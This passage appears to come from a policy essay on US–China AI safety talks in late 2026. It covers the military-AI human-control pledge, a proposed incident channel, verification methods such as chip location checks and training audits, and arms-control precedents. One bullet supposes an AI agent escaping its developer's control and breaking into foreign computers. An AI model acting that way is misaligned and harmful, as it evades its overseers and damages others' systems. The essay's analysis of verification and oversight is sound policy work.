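None of this shows that Bessent made the agreement up, since Xi could have accepted the idea in conversation and left his officials to decide later how much to publish. But after Lima the Chinese government put the nuclear promise in its own summary, so it evidently can confirm such an agreement when it wants to. A promise that only one government has announced is weaker, because the other can later deny having made it.

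Bessent also described the pledge in three ways, each implying a different rule. AsiaOne reports that he first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and finally that no major operation should be launched without a human. Under the first rule, a person would have to take part each time an air defence system fired at an incoming missile, whereas under the last, a general could approve an invasion and leave every later attack to machines.

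"Involved" is also vague, because it could mean spending an hour examining the evidence or two seconds pressing a button. As of late November, neither government had explained how the pledge would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

The next chance to settle the wording is in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami. A sentence published by both governments would be more useful than another interview.

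### A channel without instructions

Bessent wants each country to warn the other quickly about serious incidents involving its AI models. He also wants the dialogue to cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep humans in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

But neither government has publicly defined an incident. Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which events would be serious enough to count, or what each country would tell the other. They also have not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted two days before the Shenzhen meeting.

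Several kinds of event could qualify, and they call for different responses:

- An AI agent escapes its developer's control and starts breaking into foreign computers. The developer's government would want to say quickly that it had not ordered an attack.
- Criminals use an open-weight Chinese model to shut down an American hospital. Beijing may know less about the attack than Washington does.
- A laboratory finds during testing that its new model can design a dangerous virus. Warning the other country might help it prepare, but would also reveal what the model can do.
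- A military AI system fires by mistake. The two armed forces would have minutes to prevent retaliation.

A channel would help most in the first and last cases, where an accident could look like an attack. In the third, a government has good reasons to keep quiet. It may not even know, if the company has not reported its results.

A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union offers a model for the definitions. The two countries promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised event that might set off a nuclear weapon. They also agreed to report unidentified objects on their missile-warning systems if these could create a risk of nuclear war. An AI version could require each government to warn the other whenever it learned that software from its territory was attacking the other's power grid without official permission.

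The Treasury has led the talks on the American side, and officials have discussed AI alongside tariffs. That gives AI a regular place on the agenda, but an official who specialises in import duties may not be the right person to call in an emergency involving a drone. The armed forces have separate contacts, including a crisis-communication working group that met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Wang (2026), *Defence ministry spokesman answers questions on recent military matters*. Neither government has explained how these military contacts would work with the Treasury-led talks.

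### How good do the checks have to be?

A country can't expect to catch every violation. It needs to make cheating a bad bet. If breaking a deal secretly would be worth *g* to a government, and being caught would cost it *L*, cheating pays unless the chance of being caught is above

g / (g + L).

If a government gains 10 by cheating undetected and loses 30 if caught, a 25% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If it loses only 5, the chance has to be 67%. Leaders who think a secret lead in AI would let them dominate the world might value it at 200, and even with a loss of 30 the chance of detection would have to be 87%. A government that talks as if AI decides everything therefore makes agreements harder to verify, because its rival will assume it has a very strong motive to cheat.

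Checks also have to work quickly. If AI capability doubled every three months, a country that broke a limit on AI development could have AI four times as capable by the time its rival noticed six months later. By contrast, a country that took six months to notice a rival's banned missile factory might still have years before the missiles were ready.

### What each country can see

Large data centres are hard to hide. A site with 100,000 advanced chips needs roughly 150 megawatts of electricity, along with power lines and cooling equipment on the roof. The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of American data centres from satellite pictures and building permits. Governments have better satellites, so each country can probably keep a reasonably good list of the other's biggest sites without asking permission. But a developer can make its computing harder to spot by spreading it over several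 smaller sites, or by putting chips inside a factory that already uses a lot of power.

The next step is to count and locate the chips. One method measures how quickly a chip replies to a message. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so in 10 milliseconds a message can travel at most about 1,000 km and back. A chip that replies to a computer in Singapore within that time cannot be in Shanghai, 3,800 km away. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne described this method in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). It needs little new technology, but it doesn't show what a chip is doing.

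To check how a developer trained a model, inspectors need access to the data centre. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to limit the intrusion. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a record of the training run. Inspectors would then pick a few chips at random, repeat small parts of the calculation and check whether the results matched.

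Random checks are more likely to catch a banned project when it uses a larger share of a country's chips. In a hypothetical example roughly based on current shares, the United States has 70 units of computing power, China has 10, and a banned project needs 2. The project would use 20% of China's chips but about 3% of America's. To have a 95% chance of finding a chip used for the project, inspectors would need to check about 14 chips in China and about 100 in the United States. China would therefore need more access to American data centres than the United States would need to Chinese ones, and both Congress and the companies would dislike that.

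The method works only for chips that inspectors know about. If CNAS's middle estimate is right, smugglers took enough chips into China in 2024 alone to train a leading model in secret. Better export enforcement would make a future agreement easier to verify, so advocates of healthy competition have a reason to support stronger enforcement even if they dislike the export limits.

Researchers have also made progress on checking which model a data centre is running. Inspectors can give a trusted copy of the declared model the same questions that the data centre's model answered and compare the results, although even the same model's answers vary slightly because chips round numbers differently. In *DiFR* (2025), Adam Karvonen and colleagues showed how to allow for this variation. Their method could detect a heavily compressed substitute within 300 words or word fragments of output. But neither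 country wants to hand the other a copy of its best model, so inspectors would have to make the comparison in a sealed facility that both countries trusted, which nobody has built.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues identified six largely independent ways to check on large AI projects. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. If one method fails or a government finds a way around it, the others may still work. They concluded that countries could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but that engineers had yet to build or properly test many of the tools.

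| Promise | What would show a violation | Is the method ready? |
|---|---|---|
| Build no data centre above an agreed size | Buildings, power lines and cooling equipment | Yes, for large sites |
| Keep chips at declared places | Delays in the chips' replies, and spot checks | Mostly, for declared chips |
| Test a large model before releasing it | Training records and repeated calculations | Tested only in research |
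| Have a human approve every attack | Records inside the weapon's control system | No |

The last row is the promise Bessent announced. A drone that waits for human permission can look identical to one that doesn't, and an engineer could change the setting after the inspectors left. Two physicists, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, suggested a partial solution in 2013. A weapon would record the evidence shown to its operator and the operator's decision. The army would immediately give the other country a code calculated from the record, like a fingerprint of it. If a dispute arose, the army could release the record, and the code would prove that nobody had altered it since.

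This could show that a human had approved a particular attack, but not that the army had recorded every attack or that the operator had time to think. No army is likely to hand over even a fingerprint of its operations during a war. For now, the pledge depends on each government's own reasons for keeping it. Those reasons are weaker for drones than for nuclear weapons because waiting for a human can lose a battle.

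### Safety research that rivals can share

Governments don't need much trust to share research that would be safe in a rival's hands. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), Ben Bucknall and colleagues examined which research qualifies. They warned that joint research could make AI more powerful, help the rival in particular, reveal secrets, or let the rival do harm, for example by planting a flaw in shared software.

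They thought research on verification was among the most suitable areas for cooperation. A device that proves how a chip has been used does little to improve a missile, and both countries need to understand it before either will rely on it. If Americans built it alone, Chinese engineers would suspect a backdoor. They also favoured shared procedures for tasks such as assessing a model's risks or reporting an incident.

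Other safety research is harder to share. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers began partly as safety research, but it also turned awkward text generators into products that hundreds of millions of people wanted. A method that makes an AI obey its developer would also make a military AI more obedient. Advocates can reply that an army's AI is less dangerous to everyone if it follows orders. American officials reasoned similarly when they told Moscow about locks for nuclear weapons. The argument works well for preventing accidents, but it is much weaker if the AI is ordered to attack.

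The two countries could safely share only some of their work on tests for dangerous abilities. They could agree on how many experts should examine a model and how long they should try to misuse it. They should not exchange the questions and answers from a test on biological weapons, because these might serve as a recipe. For tests of cyberattack ability, even a model's score is sensitive.

Researchers from American and Chinese institutions have found some common ground without their governments. In 2025 they helped write the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which identifies safety problems that competing companies and countries share an interest in solving.

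### Have earlier promises held?

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages took about twelve hours to reach Washington and be decoded. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct teleprinter link the following year. Both used it during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when Washington told Moscow that American aircraft were in the air to help a damaged US ship. Neither government had to trust the other about weapons to use the hotline, as long as each believed that the other might want to prevent a misunderstanding.

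China's record with hotlines is worse. In 2008 the American and Chinese defence ministries agreed to set one up. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined. Beijing said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a call. An AI channel could fail in the same way, since a government may refuse to talk in order to show anger.

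The incidents-at-sea agreement of 1972 is more encouraging. American and Soviet warships had been bumping into each other and practising attacks at close range. The two navies banned simulated attacks on each other's ships, agreed on warning signals and met every year to review complaints. Dangerous encounters became less common, although Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea in 1988. The rules worked partly because each captain could see when the other broke them, and partly because each navy wanted to protect its own sailors.

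The United States and China agreed on similar rules for ships and aircraft in 2014, but the Pentagon still counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. In August 2022 China cancelled the regular safety talks to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives. After Biden and Xi met in November 2023, the talks resumed and the Pentagon reported fewer risky intercepts. The two navies met again in Shanghai on 18–20 November 2026 and reviewed how well they had kept the rules, according to China's defence ministry. The rules are still in place, but they have worked best when relations were already improving.

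The closest precedent for AI is the promise Obama and Xi made in September 2015 that neither government would steal trade secrets through hacking to help its companies. Both remained free to spy for military and political purposes. *Red Line Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security firm FireEye, found that break-ins by suspected Chinese groups had fallen sharply. But the fall had begun in mid-2014, a year before the promise, and 13 groups were still breaking into companies afterwards. Other events may also have contributed to the fall. China was reorganising its armed forces at the time, the United States had charged five Chinese officers with hacking, and Obama had threatened sanctions.

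The improvement did not last. In 2018 American officials said China was breaking the agreement. The Justice Department charged two hackers over a campaign against more than 45 technology companies, and said the two had worked with China's Ministry of State Security.

Both sides of the AI debate can use this case. Sceptics can say that Beijing kept its word for two or three years at most, and perhaps never meant to. Advocates can say that hacking fell while the United States backed a clear rule with a credible threat of punishment, and rose again as relations deteriorated into a trade war. The case also shows that a promise can be useful without inspectors, because American companies found the break-ins on their own networks and could often trace them to China. AI laboratories could do the same if the two countries banned the theft of model parameters.

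A worse precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspections. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, the Soviet government blamed bad meat. Russia did not admit the real cause until 1992.

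This is the outcome that critics of the fourth premise fear, since one country held back and the other exploited its restraint. Even so, the United States was probably no less safe for keeping its promise, because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and biological weapons would have added little. Restraint is safest where a country can protect itself by other means. If autonomous weapons turned out to decide battles, an American government that stopped letting AI choose targets would be giving up much more.

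### American doubts about China

Some American sceptics think Beijing wants talks mainly to gain time. China is behind in computing power, so a pause in American development would help it catch up. It can also offer safety talks in exchange for chips, and it complained about technology restrictions at the first meeting in Geneva. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan, which suggests it treats dialogue as a favour it can withdraw.

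Sceptics also point out that the United States is easier to watch than China. Employees of American companies talk to reporters, and the companies fight the government in open court. If both countries made a promise that nobody could verify, Americans would probably learn if their own government broke it, while Chinese citizens might never hear about a Chinese violation.

The events of November weaken the claim that talks would soften American policy. The administration announced new limits on renting chips to Chinese companies on the Monday before the Shenzhen meeting, and they took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, so it evidently felt able to talk and tighten its controls at the same time. The trade truce of 2025 is better evidence for the claim, since the United States suspended a wider blacklist to get rare earths. The obvious precaution is to keep chips out of the safety talks, which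 would be easier if the Treasury did not run both.

Talks can also benefit a country that doesn't trust its partner. Former American officials told Chow that the talks give Washington valuable insight into China's progress, risks and weaknesses. Chinese officials can learn about American AI from the same meetings, but they can already read a great deal about it in English.

The order of the promises matters because only some of them depend on verification. The United States would lose nothing by keeping humans in control of its own nuclear weapons, or by warning Beijing about a runaway AI agent, even if China cheated. A joint pause in AI development would need verification, because one country could secretly continue and gain a lead. Until inspectors can check large data centres, sceptics have good reason to oppose a pause that relies on trust.

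### Chinese doubts about the United States

Chinese officials have their own reasons to suspect bad faith. When Bessent announced the pledge on military decisions in an interview, he also said that American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He saw no conflict between the pledge and that aim. To Beijing, a safety request from a rival that is also restricting chips can look like an attempt to make the American lead permanent.

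Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about an AI declaration that the United States had reportedly signed with nine other countries. A spokeswoman answered that AI belonged to all humanity and that nobody should form closed, exclusive groups around it, according to Yicai's *Foreign ministry: all parties should work together on AI* (2026).

In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, to coordinate rules and help poorer countries use AI. The Trump administration rejects global control of AI, and Trump repeated this as Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Beijing has presented the organisation mainly as a way to share AI, so it would do little to help either country inspect the other.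 It could still help spread AI's gains, and if the United States refused to join, China would have more influence over the organisation's rules.

Monitoring devices that reassure Washington may make Beijing fear that they could be used to spy on China or disable its chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained hidden features that could track the chips or switch them off. Nvidia denied that they did. American lawmakers were then proposing to require location checks on exported chips, so the suspicion was not absurd. Devices that engineers from both countries had designed and could take apart would be easier to accept.

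China also has to worry that American promises will not outlast the president who makes them. The Geneva talks lapsed when the administration changed, and Washington reversed its chip rules several times in 2025. A treaty would be more durable, but two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve it, which seems very unlikely.

Beijing has one advantage in judging American sincerity: Chinese officials can read court cases and contract documents that reveal what the Pentagon asked its AI suppliers to allow. If the Pentagon began requiring human approval in those contracts, the pledge would be easier to believe. China could respond by putting the same requirement in its army's published purchase requests.

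The incident channel is even easier to test. Operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline sent each other test messages every hour, the Americans on even hours and the Soviets on odd ones, so both sides knew that the line worked and that somebody was there. The United States and China could start with a daily message and a practice alert every few months. If one side stopped answering, the other would find out before a real emergency.
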